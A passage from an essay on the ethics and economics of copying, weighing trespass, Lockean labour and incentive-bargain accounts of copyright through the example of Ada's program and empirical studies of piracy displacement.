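In *Is Downloading Really Stealing?* (The Conversation, 2015), the philosopher Christian Barry says he thinks illegal downloading is more like trespassing on someone's land than taking it away. If someone downloads your film, you can still use it, and they have only bypassed your ability to exclude them. Barry rejects the message once shown before films in Australia, which equated downloading with stealing a handbag, but he also rejects the view that downloading has no victims.

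American copyright law already resembles trespass law. Gordon explains that anyone who deliberately crosses a boundary is a trespasser, and anyone who deliberately copies a substantial part of a protected work infringes copyright. Neither owner has to prove any harm. Honest mistakes are no excuse for either, and in 1976 a court found that George Harrison had infringed copyright in a song by copying it subconsciously. Copiers have broader defences than trespassers. An emergency can excuse trespass, as when a family in a storm ties up their boat at a stranger's island, while the American doctrine of fair use can excuse copying that is valuable to society even without an emergency.

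Gordon thinks the law should move away from the trespass model because works are non-rivalrous and copiers rarely disturb the owner's private life. She quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1908 that someone could copy a work "a thousand miles from the owner" without the owner ever knowing. Her main argument is that owners of works are less likely than landowners to put what they own to its best use, because people generally try harder to avoid losses than to win gains. A landowner notices a rival use because it threatens her own, but a novelist may ignore a harmless use that could have earned her a fee. Gordon would therefore make many owners of works prove harm to win a case. She admits that this argument is partly speculation and calls for more evidence.

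Even if her psychology is right, Ripstein could reply that it is beside the point, because your right to control your bed doesn't depend on whether that control leads to the best use of beds. But this reply helps Ada only if the program is hers in the way that the bed is yours. The napper used your bed, but if Ben copies the program from one of Ada's customers, he uses his own computer and leaves Ada's disk untouched. Kinsella could agree that the nap is wrong and still deny that Ben wronged Ada, because he and Palmer object to an author's control over other people's paper and computers. Suppose the stranger had instead seen a photograph of your bedroom, built an identical one in his own house, and slept there. You might find this unsettling, but he would not have trespassed. The man in *Dougherty v Stepp* measured the land, but he was a trespasser because he walked onto it, and he would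 not have been one if he had measured it from the road.

Judges have been reluctant to find a wrong even where someone uses an owner's building without touching it. *Property and Projection*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes protesters and advertisers who project images onto other people's buildings, such as the union members who projected a message about a Nevada restaurant's health code violations onto the restaurant. In two cases that reached the courts, the owners lost because light is intangible and the projections had done no economic harm. The article proposes that judges recognise "appropriative harm", which an owner suffers when others take control of her property for their own ends without damaging it. This would be a natural way to describe Ada's complaint too, except that the union needed the restaurant's wall, whereas Ben needs nothing of Ada's except the program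 itself once copies are in circulation.

So the comparison with trespass works only if Ada has a right over the program as well as the disk. If she does, copying the program in your own home wrongs her as surely as breaking into someone's house for a nap wrongs the owner. But only someone who already owns a thing has a right to exclude others from it, and the nap example does not explain how anyone comes to own a program. You own your bed because you bought it from its previous owner, but Ada did not buy her program from anyone. Her most obvious claim to it is that she made it.

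## The view that makers own what they make

Anyone who says Ada owns her program because she made it has to explain how work creates ownership. John Locke gave the best-known explanation, and many defenders of copyright rely on it, though he was writing about acorns and fields.

### Locke's argument

In his *Second Treatise* of 1689, Locke supposed that God gave the earth to everyone in common. If so, it is hard to see how one person could have the right to eat an apple without asking everyone else. Locke's answer has four steps.

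1. Everyone owns his own person, and nobody else has any right to it.
2. He therefore owns his labour.
3. When he removes something from the state in which nature left it, he mixes his labour with it, and so joins to it something of his own.
4. Nobody else can then have a right to the thing, provided that he has left "enough, and as good" for other people.

Locke argued that a man who picks up acorns under an oak owns them once he has gathered them, because if gathering did not make them his, boiling or eating them could not either. Locke thought the man did not need everyone's consent, since he would have starved waiting for it. Similarly, he thought that someone who clears and plants a piece of unowned land owns as much of it as he can cultivate and use.

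Locke set two limits on what people could take. The first was that they could not let it go to waste, since a person who let venison rot had taken what belonged to his neighbours. The second was the condition in the fourth step, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso. Locke argued that nobody could complain about another man's long drink from a river if a whole river of the same water was left. He also wrote that a man who meddled with his neighbour's field when equally good land was available wanted "the benefit of another's Pains, which he had no right to". Ada could say the same about Ben, who could write his own program but would rather have hers.

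### Why a program seems easier to own than a field

Locke's proviso is hard to satisfy with land because the supply is limited. He thought the first farmers left plenty for others and even added to what everyone had. He reasoned that a man who got as much from ten cultivated acres as from a hundred wild ones in effect gave ninety acres to mankind. But he conceded that in a settled country like England, enclosing part of a common left the other commoners worse off.

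Writing a program does not use up anything comparable. If Ada writes one and keeps it to herself, other people lose nothing they had, and they can write as many programs as they could before. The American law professor Justin Hughes argued in 1988 that Locke's theory has fewer problems with works than with physical things. William Fisher, in *Theories of Intellectual Property*, gives two reasons why people find the theory especially apt for works. Their raw materials, facts and concepts, do seem to be held in common, and labour seems to account for much of their value. Locke attributed at least nine-tenths of the value of most useful products to labour, and for a program the share must be higher still.

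In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick restated the proviso to say that people may not acquire permanent ownership of an unowned thing if this worsens the position of others who can no longer use it, without compensating them. He did not count losing chances to acquire things, or losing customers to a new competitor, as worsening someone's position. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes, and neither may the owner of one of several water holes if the others dry up.

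Nozick contrasted the owner of the water hole with a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Even if patients will die without the drug, the researcher has not violated the proviso, because he has not deprived them of anything. They can get the same chemicals as easily as he did. Similarly, Nozick argued, the only surgeon able to perform some operation does not violate the proviso by eating ordinary food to stay alive.

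This example gives less support to copyright and patents than it seems to. Nozick's researcher owns some pills, much as Ada owns a disk. His ownership is harmless because other people can still buy the chemicals and do as they like with them. If he also held a patent, they could buy the chemicals but not make the drug. Nozick answered that a patent deprives no one of anything if the drug would not exist without the inventor. That is a good answer to copiers, but he recognised that it does not answer people who would have made the discovery themselves.

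### What people deserve for their work

Nozick doubted that mixing labour with a thing makes it one's own. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that the idea is incoherent, because actions cannot be mixed with objects. Many of Locke's modern followers therefore rely on desert instead, arguing that Ada deserves something for having made a useful program.

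In *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989), the philosopher Edwin Hettinger accepted that people can deserve rewards for their work, but argued that the reward could be a fee, a prize, public funding, gratitude or recognition instead of ownership of what they made. A lifeguard who saves a swimmer deserves a great deal without coming to own the swimmer. Law & Liberty's *Why "If Value, Then Rights" Is Untenable* makes a similar reply to the law professor Adam Mossoff. It grants that Locke would have admired intellectual labour, but points out that approving of someone's work does not establish an exclusive right to the result.

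Hettinger also argued that a maker is not responsible for all the value of what she makes, because she builds on earlier work. If several people are trying to lift a car and one more person gives just enough help, he does not deserve all the credit. Ada's program depends on a programming language, mathematical methods and a computer that other people devised. Locke's own example of a loaf of bread suggests the same problem. To show how little of its value comes from nature, he listed the people whose work went into it, including the ploughman, the thresher, the baker, the people who trained the oxen and those who felled the timber for the plough. The baker pays for his flour, and some of the money reaches the farmer, but Ada has paid nothing to most of the people whose ideas she used.

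She can reply that Ben is free to use the same ideas. He already has the programming language and wants what she did with it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Ben's claim to the program is as strong as hers. But it doesn't show that she deserves whatever people will pay when only she is allowed to supply copies.

Mossoff thinks Hettinger attacked a straw man. According to Legal History Blog's *Mossoff on Locke and Marx* (2012), he accuses Hettinger of turning Locke's theory into one in which physical labour creates economic value in proportion to effort. Mossoff reads Locke as talking about production, which is intellectual as well as physical. If he is right, the exact share of the program's market price that is due to Ada does not matter. But Hettinger could still reply that a producer may deserve some reward other than exclusive control.

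### Whether a work needs an owner

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin raised a different objection in *Lockean Arguments for Private Intellectual Property* (2001). Locke held that the world began as common property, so he needed a reason to let anyone own part of it privately. His reason was that fruit and venison are no use to anyone until they belong to someone, since two people cannot be nourished by the same mouthful. Shiffrin argues that this reason does not apply to most intellectual works, because many people can make full use of a work without any of them owning it. Locke's own premises therefore suggest that such works should stay in common.

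Shiffrin begins from common ownership, so her argument does not need Hume's premise that property is only for scarce things. It is strongest for things that people find, such as theorems and facts about nature. Ada can object that her program was never part of the common stock, because she created it. But she made it out of common ideas, and it is an open question whether her work was enough to take the result out of the common. Locke's river example gives her little support, because he said that a man who leaves as much as another can use "does as good as take nothing at all", and Ben leaves Ada her whole program.

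In *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*, the philosopher Adam Moore (2012) offers a version of Locke's argument that does not depend on a need for private ownership. He argues that the creator of a work has a weak claim to control it, based on effort, merit or respect for her as a person who runs her own life. If her control makes nobody worse off than they were immediately before she created the work, nobody has grounds to object, and her weak claim becomes a property right. Moore imagines a cook who perfects a recipe for spicy noodles after weeks of failure and keeps it in his head. Anyone who wants the recipe can accept the cook's terms or go without it.

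In another of Moore's examples, Fred writes down a recipe and Ginger snatches the note. If Fred has forgotten the ingredients, he has lost the recipe, but if he has a perfect memory, he still has it. Moore thinks Ginger wrongs him either way, because his right to control what he created doesn't depend on his memory. The case where Fred remembers the recipe is close to Ada's when Ben copies her disk and leaves it with her.

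Moore rejects the idea that people should be free to use whatever they can all use at once. Bank records and private thoughts are non-rivalrous too, and nobody concludes that they should be open to everyone. He also borrows an example of a doctor who puts people into a trance and makes them work in his laboratory all night, but leaves them fully rested. Like Ripstein's nap, this shows that using something can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. But the doctor's victims already had a right to control their bodies. Moore has to prove that Ada has a similar right to control her program.

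Moore asks who could complain about an author's control if it makes nobody worse off. Ben can ask the same about his copy if he would never have bought the program. Moore can answer that Ada's claim came first, so Ben was not taking something unclaimed. But then Moore's argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which he says establishes only a weak claim. To strengthen that claim, he imagines that Smith spends days making an artefact, leaves it, and returns to find that Jones has taken it. Moore thinks Smith may defend the value he created, since he put part of his life into it. That seems right, but Ada still has her program after Ben copies it.

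### People who depend on a work, and people who make it again

Before her article on trespass, Gordon argued in *A Property Right in Self-Expression* (1993) that no amount of labour can earn someone a right to harm others or to impair their access to the common. Moore quotes her example of an inventor whose enzyme improves people's health. The authorities add it to the drinking water, and some people become unable to digest ordinary food without it. If the inventor can then stop others from making the enzyme, these people may starve with plenty of food around them. Moore agrees that this would harm people who had never consented to take the enzyme, but he doubts that the inventor would do wrong by withdrawing it from people who had knowingly accepted the risk.

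Moore takes a harder line on an example of Waldron's. A dying man has accepted his fate when he learns that someone has developed a cure and is withholding it from him because of his politics. Waldron counts the man's bitterness as a real hardship. Moore replies that a person whose lover leaves may be just as bitter, and that few people would call this a moral injury. Moore's theory needs a narrow idea of harm here, and people who find the inventor's refusal monstrous will probably count that as a flaw in the theory.

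Independent inventors are a problem for any version of the argument. Locke said that nobody but the labourer could have a right to what he mixed his labour with. This makes sense for fields, since two people can hardly clear the same acre independently. But Cara could write the same program as Ada without seeing Ada's. If labour gives Ada a right to the program, Cara's labour gives her one too. Nozick concluded that independent inventors should be free to use and sell their own inventions, though they might have to prove that they had not copied.

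Moore's stricter condition causes problems even without patents. He imagines that Fred and Ginger write nearly identical programs at the same time, and that Fred signs a distribution deal that keeps Ginger out of the market. If lost opportunities count as harm, Fred seems to violate the proviso just by selling his own work. Moore admits that his condition may be too strict, but adds that Ginger had the opportunity only because of the property system that let Fred beat her to market, and that the same system may compensate her in other ways.

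The philosopher Hugh Breakey agrees with Moore that makers can have rights that do not depend on what benefits society. In *Liberalism and Intellectual Property Rights* (2009), he defended limited copyrights and patents using little more than people's rights to use their own ideas and to make contracts. But in *Natural Intellectual Property Rights and the Public Domain* (2010), he argued that no theory of natural rights can support very strong copyrights or patents. Such theories rely on principles like self-ownership, not interfering with others, not making them worse off, and applying the same rules to everyone. He argues that each one limits the scope, strength and duration of a maker's rights. Ada, for example, could not consistently claim a permanent veto over people who build on her program when she built on other people's ideas without asking.

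### What Ada would be entitled to

Suppose that Ada does gain some right by writing the program. If it is only a right to sell copies, Ben does not violate it when he copies her disk without taking it, because she can still sell to anyone who wants to buy. He may no longer want to buy a copy, but she had no right to have him as a customer.

Hettinger's objections leave open the possibility that Ada has a right to be paid instead. Ben could then make the copy and pay her afterwards, and he would wrong her only if he didn't pay. That would make him more like someone who doesn't pay his debts than a thief. He might also owe less than £50, since Ada can charge that much partly because she can refuse to supply him. If the public had already paid her to write the program, he might owe her nothing.

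A right to credit is easier to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that continental European law gives creators "moral rights", including the right to claim authorship. Some philosophers base these rights on the maker's personality, but labour supports them too. Giving Ada credit takes almost nothing from other people, and if Cara wrote the same program independently, both can be credited. Ben can use his copy at home without violating this right, but he would violate it if he passed the program off as his own, even if he had paid for it.

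Only a right to forbid all copying makes Ben's copy wrong regardless of what he does with it or whether he would have bought one. The argument has most trouble justifying this right, because it has to explain how Ada's work on her own computer gives her control over what strangers do with theirs. Her claim is strongest for the source code, which she has shown to nobody, like the cook with the noodle recipe. But Ben got the code from her disk, and even Kinsella thinks he wronged her by using the disk without permission. If he had copied the program from a willing customer instead, Ada would need the right to forbid all copying.

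The labour argument is least helpful about how long any of these rights should last. Ownership of a field normally has no end date, and Spooner thought the same should be true of ideas. Nozick suggested that a patent should last roughly as long as it would have taken someone else to make the invention. This rule makes sense for machines but would give strange results for copyright. Someone else would probably have written a program that did the same job as Ada's within a few years, so a patent on it would expire quickly. But nobody would ever have written the same thousands of lines of code, or the same novel, so the copyright might never expire. American law does make copyrights last much longer than patents, with a term of seventy years after the author's death, compared with twenty years for most patents.

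In a 1694 memorandum on the law that regulated printing, Locke himself suggested that property in a book should end fifty or seventy years after the author's death or the first printing. But the amount of work the author did does not change over time, so the choice of date has to rest on something other than labour.

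## The view that rights over copying are a bargain to get works made

People who see copyright as a bargain think it should last just long enough to get people to write new works. They think Ada has no claim to her program until the law gives her one, and that the law does so only to get more programs written.

English and American lawmakers have often explained copyright as a bargain to get works made. Parliament passed the Statute of Anne in 1710 to encourage learned men to write useful books, and many scholars treat it as the first modern copyright law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statute gave authors rights for fourteen years, and for fourteen more if they were still alive then. In 1769 an English court held that authors also had an inherent right to control their work, whatever the statute provided, but the House of Lords rejected that ruling five years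 later.

### Access against incentive

In a 1962 essay on invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the conflict between sharing information widely and paying people to produce it. Once a piece of information exists, sharing it costs next to nothing, so society gets the most from it if everyone can have it at that price. But nobody can make a living by selling at that price, and if the law lets the producer charge more, some people who could have used the information go without. Arrow also saw that inventors struggle to sell ideas without legal protection, because a buyer can't tell what an idea is worth until he knows it, and by then he has it for free.

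Paul Romer applied the same reasoning to economic growth. When many firms compete to sell the same design, its price falls towards the cost of making one more copy, which leaves nothing to pay the designer. In his model, firms therefore pay for research only because they get some monopoly over the results.

If legislators grant a monopoly to get works made, they should grant no more than they need to. In 1969 William Nordhaus applied this reasoning to how long a patent should last. Each extra year encourages a little more invention, but the gains shrink as the term grows. Each extra year also makes everyone wait longer for cheap access to all inventions, including those that people would have made anyway. The best term is the one at which another year would do as much harm as good.

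### Ada's program in numbers

Suppose that a hundred people could use Ada's program and that its value to them is spread evenly from £0 to £100. Extra copies cost nothing to make. If she charges £50, the fifty people who value it at more than that buy it, and she earns £2,500. Any other single price would earn her less (£2,400 at £40 or £60, for example). Her customers value the program at £75 on average, so together they gain £1,250 more than they pay. The other fifty go without, though they would have got £25 worth of use each, on average. Economists call this £1,250 loss a deadweight loss because nobody gains what these people lose.

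With free copying, all hundred people use the program and gain £5,000 between them, while Ada earns nothing. Which arrangement is better depends on how much money and time she spent writing the program.

| Cost of writing it | With protection | With free copying | Most it could be worth, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as she writes for fun | Written; worth £3,750 | Written; worth £5,000 | £5,000 |
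| £2,000 | Written; worth £1,750 after costs | Not written | £3,000 |
| £4,000 | Not written | Not written | £1,000 |
| £6,000 | Not written | Not written | Nothing, as it costs more than it is worth |

Protection is worthwhile in this example if the program costs something to write but no more than £2,500. If Ada would have written it anyway, protection wastes £1,250. If the program costs between £2,500 and £5,000, it is worth writing, but sales at a single price would not cover the cost. If Ada could charge each user slightly less than the program was worth to them, she would earn nearly £5,000 and every user would still buy it. Student discounts are a rough attempt at this.

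The length of protection matters in the same way. Suppose the program brings in £2,500 every year but costs £10,000 to write. Ignoring interest, Ada needs four years of protection to cover her costs. A fifth year would bring her another £2,500 and prevent use worth another £1,250, even though she would have written the program without it. But legislators cannot set a separate term for every program, and a term long enough for programs that are expensive to write is too long for cheap ones.

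### From copies to lost sales

These figures assume that either everyone pays or everyone copies, but in practice some people buy and others copy. Suppose forty of the hundred copy Ada's program, and eight of them would otherwise have bought it. A trade body might multiply forty copies by £50 and report a loss of £2,000. Ada has lost only £400, because the other thirty-two would not have bought it. The displacement rate, the share of copies that replace a purchase, is 20%.

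Ada now sells forty-two copies and earns £2,100. If the thirty-two copiers who would never have paid are typical of people who value the program below £50, they gain about £800 worth of use that nobody would otherwise have had. As long as the program cost less than £2,100 to write, the copying does no harm on this accounting, although it moves £400 from Ada to the eight copiers who would otherwise have bought the program. If it cost £2,300 and Ada expected the copying, she would not write it and everyone would lose.

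Economists have spent over twenty years trying to measure how many sales are lost to copying. This is difficult because people who love music tend to buy and copy a lot of it, and popular albums sell well and get copied heavily. Simply comparing copiers with other people, or heavily copied albums with other albums, can therefore make copying look harmless to sales, or even helpful.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, tried to get around this by using German school holidays. They obtained the logs of two file-sharing servers for the last seventeen weeks of 2002, which recorded 1.75 million downloads, and matched the songs that Americans downloaded to weekly sales of 680 albums. Many of the files came from Germany, where pupils spent more time online during the holidays. American users could then download songs faster, and downloaded more of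 them, for reasons unrelated to how much Americans wanted a particular album. If downloads replaced purchases, American sales should have dropped in those weeks. The estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Allowing for the uncertainty in their estimates, they ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, which was 3% of sales and less than a third of that year's fall.

The economist Stan Liebowitz has said this article is not credible. He calculated that a typical German school holiday changed the supply of files to Americans by only 0.14%. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) replied that he had left out pupils under twelve and over seventeen, and had relied on a survey question that probably counted people who were copying their own CDs. Germans made up 13.5% of the users in their data, and 12.6% in a separate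 company's monitoring of a larger network. The reply makes it plausible that German holidays mattered. But downloads were so concentrated on hits that the typical album had none in a typical week, so the result depends on a small number of titles. The article also describes a time when a song could take many minutes to download and many transfers never finished.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf themselves accept that most studies find some displacement, and give about 20% as a typical estimate. Their earlier survey, *File-Sharing and Copyright* (2009), said instead that copying could explain perhaps a fifth of the recent fall in music sales. This is not a displacement rate, because it doesn't depend on how many copies people made. If Ada's sales fell from fifty to ten and copying accounted for eight of the forty lost sales, it would explain a fifth of the fall, whether people had made forty copies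 or four hundred. Rob and Waldfogel did estimate a displacement rate of 20% in a survey of American students, for whom five downloaded albums replaced one CD.

A study's design seems to affect how much piracy it finds to reduce sales. Studies that track downloads of particular titles tend to find little or no displacement, while surveys of individuals find much more. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) support their work in *From Bootleg to Binge* by citing a review in which 23 of 26 peer-reviewed papers found that piracy reduced sales. Their research group receives gifts from the American film industry's trade association. The count makes it hard to believe that copying never leads to lost sales, but it does not show how many are lost.

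### Films, games and the European survey

The European Commission paid for a much larger survey to settle the question. Van der Ende, Poort and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU*, questioned 28,649 internet users in Germany, Britain, Spain, France, Poland and Sweden in the autumn of 2014. They estimated that a hundred illegal downloads or streams replaced 27 legal transactions for films and television series and 38 for books. For music the estimated net effect was zero, because extra concert visits made up for lost recording sales. For games, a hundred illegal copies went with 24 extra legal transactions, perhaps because games companies are good at selling extra levels to people who start playing for free.

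None of these four estimates was statistically reliable. The survey produced a firm answer only for a hundred recent hit films. Respondents marked which films they had seen and how they had watched each one, so the researchers could compare a person's viewing across release years. If somebody watched five of one year's films legally and five illegally, but ten of another year's films, all illegally, the extra illegal viewings had probably replaced legal ones. By this method, ten illegal viewings replaced four legal ones, which cost the industry about 5% of its sales of those films.

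According to The Next Web's *EU paid for a report that concluded piracy isn't harmful* (2017), the Commission had not published the study more than two years after it was finished. That headline overstates the findings. Van der Ende and colleagues warn that failing to prove an effect does not prove there is none, and their figure for hit films is substantial. A later survey, summarised by Infojustice, put displacement for blockbusters slightly higher, at 46%, with smaller effects in Japan and the Netherlands and larger ones in Thailand and Brazil. It estimated that illegal viewing displaced at most 4.1% of legal viewing.

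Danaher and colleagues studied what happened after Brazilian police shut down MegafilmesHD, a pirate streaming site with about sixty million visits a month, in November 2015. They used the browsing records of 2,557 Brazilians from the three months before the raid and the three months after it to compare heavy users of the site with people who had used it little or not at all. After the raid, the site's former users made 20% more visits to similar pirate sites and 6% more to Netflix. Students and unemployed people were less likely than others to turn to Netflix. This fits the example of Ada's program, where copying by people who can't afford £50 costs her nothing.

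Copying can also advertise a work. *Avengers assemble! When digital piracy increases box office demand* (Ackermann, Bradley and Cameron, 2025) separates films that gain a lot from a big screen from those that depend mainly on their story. According to TorrentFreak's *Online Piracy Can Boost Box Office Revenue, Study Suggests*, a high-quality pirate release raised weekly box-office revenue by 24.4% for spectacles and cut it by 26.6% for story films. Ada's program is closer to the story film, because a pirated copy of a program does everything the original does. How much piracy replaces legal buying and viewing also varies with people's circumstances. *Digital piracy in times of Covid-19* links lost income and extra time at home during the pandemic to lower legal sales of music and games among adults. For films and series, illegal viewing replaced legal viewing only among adults who still went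 out to work.

No single displacement rate covers all these cases, so a court or trade body that needs a figure for one work has to justify it with evidence about that kind of work. But almost all of these estimates are far below one lost sale per copy, so multiplying the number of copies by the full price greatly exaggerates the loss.

### Whether protection gets more works made

Lost sales matter to the bargain only if they lead to fewer or worse works. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf stress this in their 2009 survey and conclude that file sharing had not weakened authors' incentives to produce, partly because copying increases demand for things that go with a work, such as concerts. Testing the bargain directly would require giving copyright to some people and not to others, then comparing how much they wrote.

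Napoleon's conquests in Italy accidentally came close to an experiment on whether copyright gets more works made. According to Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyright and Creativity. Evidence from Italian Opera During the Napoleonic Age*, Lombardy and Venetia came under French control early enough to adopt France's copyright law in 1801. It gave composers exclusive rights for life, and their heirs ten more years. States that fell to France after 1804 received its new civil code instead, which did not introduce copyright where there was none. The other Italian states shared the same language and much the same culture, and until 1801 their output of operas had followed a similar trend.

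Without copyright, a theatre paid a composer once, for delivering the score. A manager elsewhere who wanted to stage a successful opera could bribe a copyist, or hire a minor composer to write new orchestral parts around the printed vocal score. The 1801 law in Lombardy and Venetia let composers charge for every production. Giorcelli and Moser counted 2,598 operas from eight states between 1770 and 1900, and found that after 1801 Lombardy and Venetia produced 2.2 more new operas a year than the trend in the other states would predict. The average before 1801 had been 1.4. Even without Milan and Venice, the main musical centres, output rose by 66%.

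Lombardy and Venetia also produced more lasting operas, relative to other states. More of their works appear in a standard reference list of notable performances, have been staged by the Metropolitan Opera in New York since 1900, or were still sold on Amazon in the 2010s. Part of this improvement came from Italian composers who returned from France and Austria after the law changed. Composers did not move in from other Italian states, so the gains did not come from drawing away their neighbours' talent.

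This is the best evidence that copyright can do what its defenders say, but it comes from an unusual market. The copiers were theatres that competed with the composer's own customers, not listeners at home, and the law got composers paid by a few dozen businesses that were easy to find. The evidence also compares having some copyright with having none. Composers wrote operas for decades without copyright, so even in this market Ada's income under free copying would not have been zero.

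### The cost of access and the length of the term

Under this bargain, the public gives up some use of the works, and the effects of a wartime programme show how large that loss can be. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, a draft of an article published in 2021, studied an American programme of 1942 that let publishers reprint German science books without the copyright owners' permission. Prices of these books fell by 25% on average. Over the following decades, English-language citations to them rose by about 67% relative to both citations to the same books in other languages and citations to similar Swiss books, which the programme could not cover because Switzerland was neutral. The cheaper books reached poor libraries as well as rich ones, while the Swiss books were held mainly at Yale and Chicago.

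In this case, lower prices seem to have let researchers do work they could not otherwise have done. The effect was larger in mathematics than in chemistry, perhaps because a chemist with a cheap book still needs a laboratory. Because the books already existed, the study does not measure what the German authors would have written if they had expected the reprints, and it provides little evidence on whether copyright should exist at all. It does suggest that protection wastes more than the £1,250 in Ada's example, because some of the people who go without a work would have used it to make new works.

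The Italian records also contain evidence on longer terms. Lombardy and Venetia extended copyright from ten years after the composer's death to thirty in 1840 and forty in 1865. Composers there wrote 5.59 new operas per state per year under the first term, 5.60 under the second and 5.1 under the third. The comparison across all of Italy also showed no gain from extensions, though it is less secure than the one for 1801. Few operas lasted long enough to benefit. Of 173 successful ones, only 27 were still being performed after 39 years, about how long copyright lasted for a typical composer under the shortest term.

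Longer copyright terms do little to encourage new work because authors value money less the further off it is. Suppose Ada will live another thirty years and her program will earn £2,500 every year for ever. At 5% interest, a copyright that ends fifty years after her death is worth about £49,000 to her today. Adding another twenty years, as Congress did in 1998, makes it worth about £49,600. The American extension also covered works whose authors were already dead, and it could not encourage them to write more.

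Long copyright terms can also make books harder to buy. Biasi and Moser cite research by Heald and by Reimers which found that American books slightly less than 95 years old, and still in copyright, were less likely to be on sale than slightly older books whose copyright had expired. A publisher that owns the rights to a forgotten novel may not think it worth reprinting, and nobody else can reprint it without permission.

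### The case for abolition

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine think the public should refuse the bargain altogether. In *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) they accept that Ada owns her copies and may sell them at whatever price she can get, but they object to her telling buyers what to do with theirs. She could still earn money, they argue, by being first to market, keeping secrets and selling services such as support. They give the example of nineteenth-century American publishers, who paid British authors for early proofs even though American law gave foreign authors no copyright, because the first edition to reach the shops sold best.

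Part of their case is a theoretical argument that competition would not drive the price down to zero before the author had been paid. Copying takes time and equipment, so copies are expensive while few exist. The first buyer will pay well for a copy from which he can make and sell others.

Suppose that, without copyright, Ada could sell twenty copies of a program at £50 before free ones were available. She would earn £1,000, so she would write any program that cost less than that. Copyright would then be needed only for programs costing between £1,000 and £2,500, and it would prevent £1,250 worth of use of every cheaper one. Abolition is therefore better for the public if most programs are cheap to write, but not if many are expensive.

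A defender of copyright can reply that the head start has shrunk. A nineteenth-century printer needed weeks to set a rival edition, while the first person to buy Ada's program could send it to the other ninety-nine the same evening. Nobody would pay much for a first copy if its value was about to collapse. The economic historian Petra Moser, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, adds that where inventors have no patents, research is likely to go to industries in which secrets are easy to keep. Abolition might therefore change what people make, even if it did not reduce how much they make. The operas are also evidence against Boldrin and Levine, since composers without copyright were paid by the first theatre, as the theory predicts, but still wrote less.

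Adam Moore, the Lockean defender of authors' rights, also argues from self-interest. In his example, two authors can each copy the other's work or leave it alone. Each does best by copying while the other refrains, but if both copy, neither can sell anything or recover the cost of writing. He concludes that both would be better off under a rule against copying. But if both copy, each also gets the other's work for free, so the argument works only if authors lose more by being unable to sell than they gain from free access. That again depends on what works cost to make.

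In 1958 the economist Fritz Machlup concluded that nobody knew enough to say whether the patent system did more good than harm, but he did not think this justified abolishing it. The evidence on copyright seems to support a similar compromise. Basic protection led to more operas, longer protection did not, and cheaper access helped science. Anyone who supports copyright for its results should therefore want terms much shorter than seventy years after the author's death.

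### Prizes, grants, levies and open licences

A monopoly is only one way of paying an author. The government could instead give Ada a grant to write the £4,000 program and let everyone copy it. Users would gain £5,000, so the public would be £1,000 better off, whereas copyright would not get the program written. But officials would have to choose which programs to fund before anyone had used them.

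Steven Shavell and Tanguy van Ypersele suggested a reward system that avoids this. The government would pay after release, once it could see how useful the work was, and authors would bear the risk of failure, as they do now. But it is hard to tell from downloads what a free program is worth. A hundred downloads would represent £5,000 of value for Ada's program, but only £10 for a toy that each user valued at 10p. Prices provide information about how much people want something, even though charging shuts some people out.

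Many European countries add a small levy to the price of blank disks and similar equipment to compensate authors for copies that people make at home. Levies rarely cover copies from pirated sources. In a Dutch case in 2014, the European Court of Justice ruled that national law could not treat private copies from pirated sources in the same way as those from lawful ones, so the levy on a blank disk does not cover everything its buyer downloads onto it. In Ada's example, a levy of £25 on each of the hundred users would match her £2,500 and let everyone have the program. But a quarter of them would pay more than the program was worth to them, as would people who bought disks to store their holiday photographs.

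Some authors do not want to charge. Under a "copyleft" licence, anyone may copy and change a program as long as they share their own versions on the same terms. This shows that people write some software without needing a monopoly on copies. But copyleft depends on copyright. If Ada released her program under such a licence and Ben sold a changed version but refused to share it on those terms, she could sue him only because she owned the copyright.

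### What Ben owes under the bargain

The bargain explains why the law might forbid Ben to copy Ada's program better than it explains why he wrongs her by copying it. If he is one of the thirty-two who would never have paid, his copy loses her no money and gives him something useful, which is a good result by the argument's own standard. But he is badly placed to judge whether he would have paid. In the European survey, people who had copied something illegally reported what they would have paid for the last thing they copied. The share willing to pay at least the market price was 66% for books, 55% for games and 51% for music, but only 21% for films and series. Many people who think they would never have bought a book they copied are therefore probably mistaken, while people who think this about a film are more often right.

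The law also has to apply one rule to everybody. If it allowed copying by people who would not have bought the work, the eight who would have bought it would claim to be among the other thirty-two, and Ada could not prove otherwise. This gives legislators a good reason to forbid all forty copies. But Ben may know that his own copy does no harm, and whether he still has a reason to obey is an old problem for any morality that judges rules by their results.

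Much also depends on whether the terms of the bargain are fair. There is little evidence that the last decades of copyright get anything written, so someone who copies a novel sixty years after its author's death deprives no future reader of a book. He may have a duty to obey the law, but the bargain gives him hardly any other reason not to copy. The law professor Jonathan Barnett doubts that the terms come from a calculation of the public good. In *What's So Bad About Stealing?* (2011), he argues that they result from a struggle in which publishers lobby for more protection and technology firms for less, while ordinary users simply copy. In his view, "Thou shalt not steal" cannot settle the matter, because the commandment contains no principle for deciding which works it covers. American law began protecting foreign authors only in 1891 and public performances of music only in 1897, and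 unauthorized use did not obviously become theft on those dates.

Displacement studies matter to Ben's case only for people who already judge copying by its effects. Ripstein would say that an owner's permission matters even if economists proved that copying never cost anyone a sale. Proof that every copy cost a sale would not persuade Kinsella either, since he would still say that Ada had no right to her customers. Lost sales also don't distinguish a copier from an honest competitor like Cara, who would cost Ada the same £400 by winning over eight of her customers.

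On the bargain view, Cara does differ from the copiers in one way, because she did the work of writing her own program while they used Ada's without paying their share. The forty-two people who paid £50 might think that unfair to them as well as to Ada.

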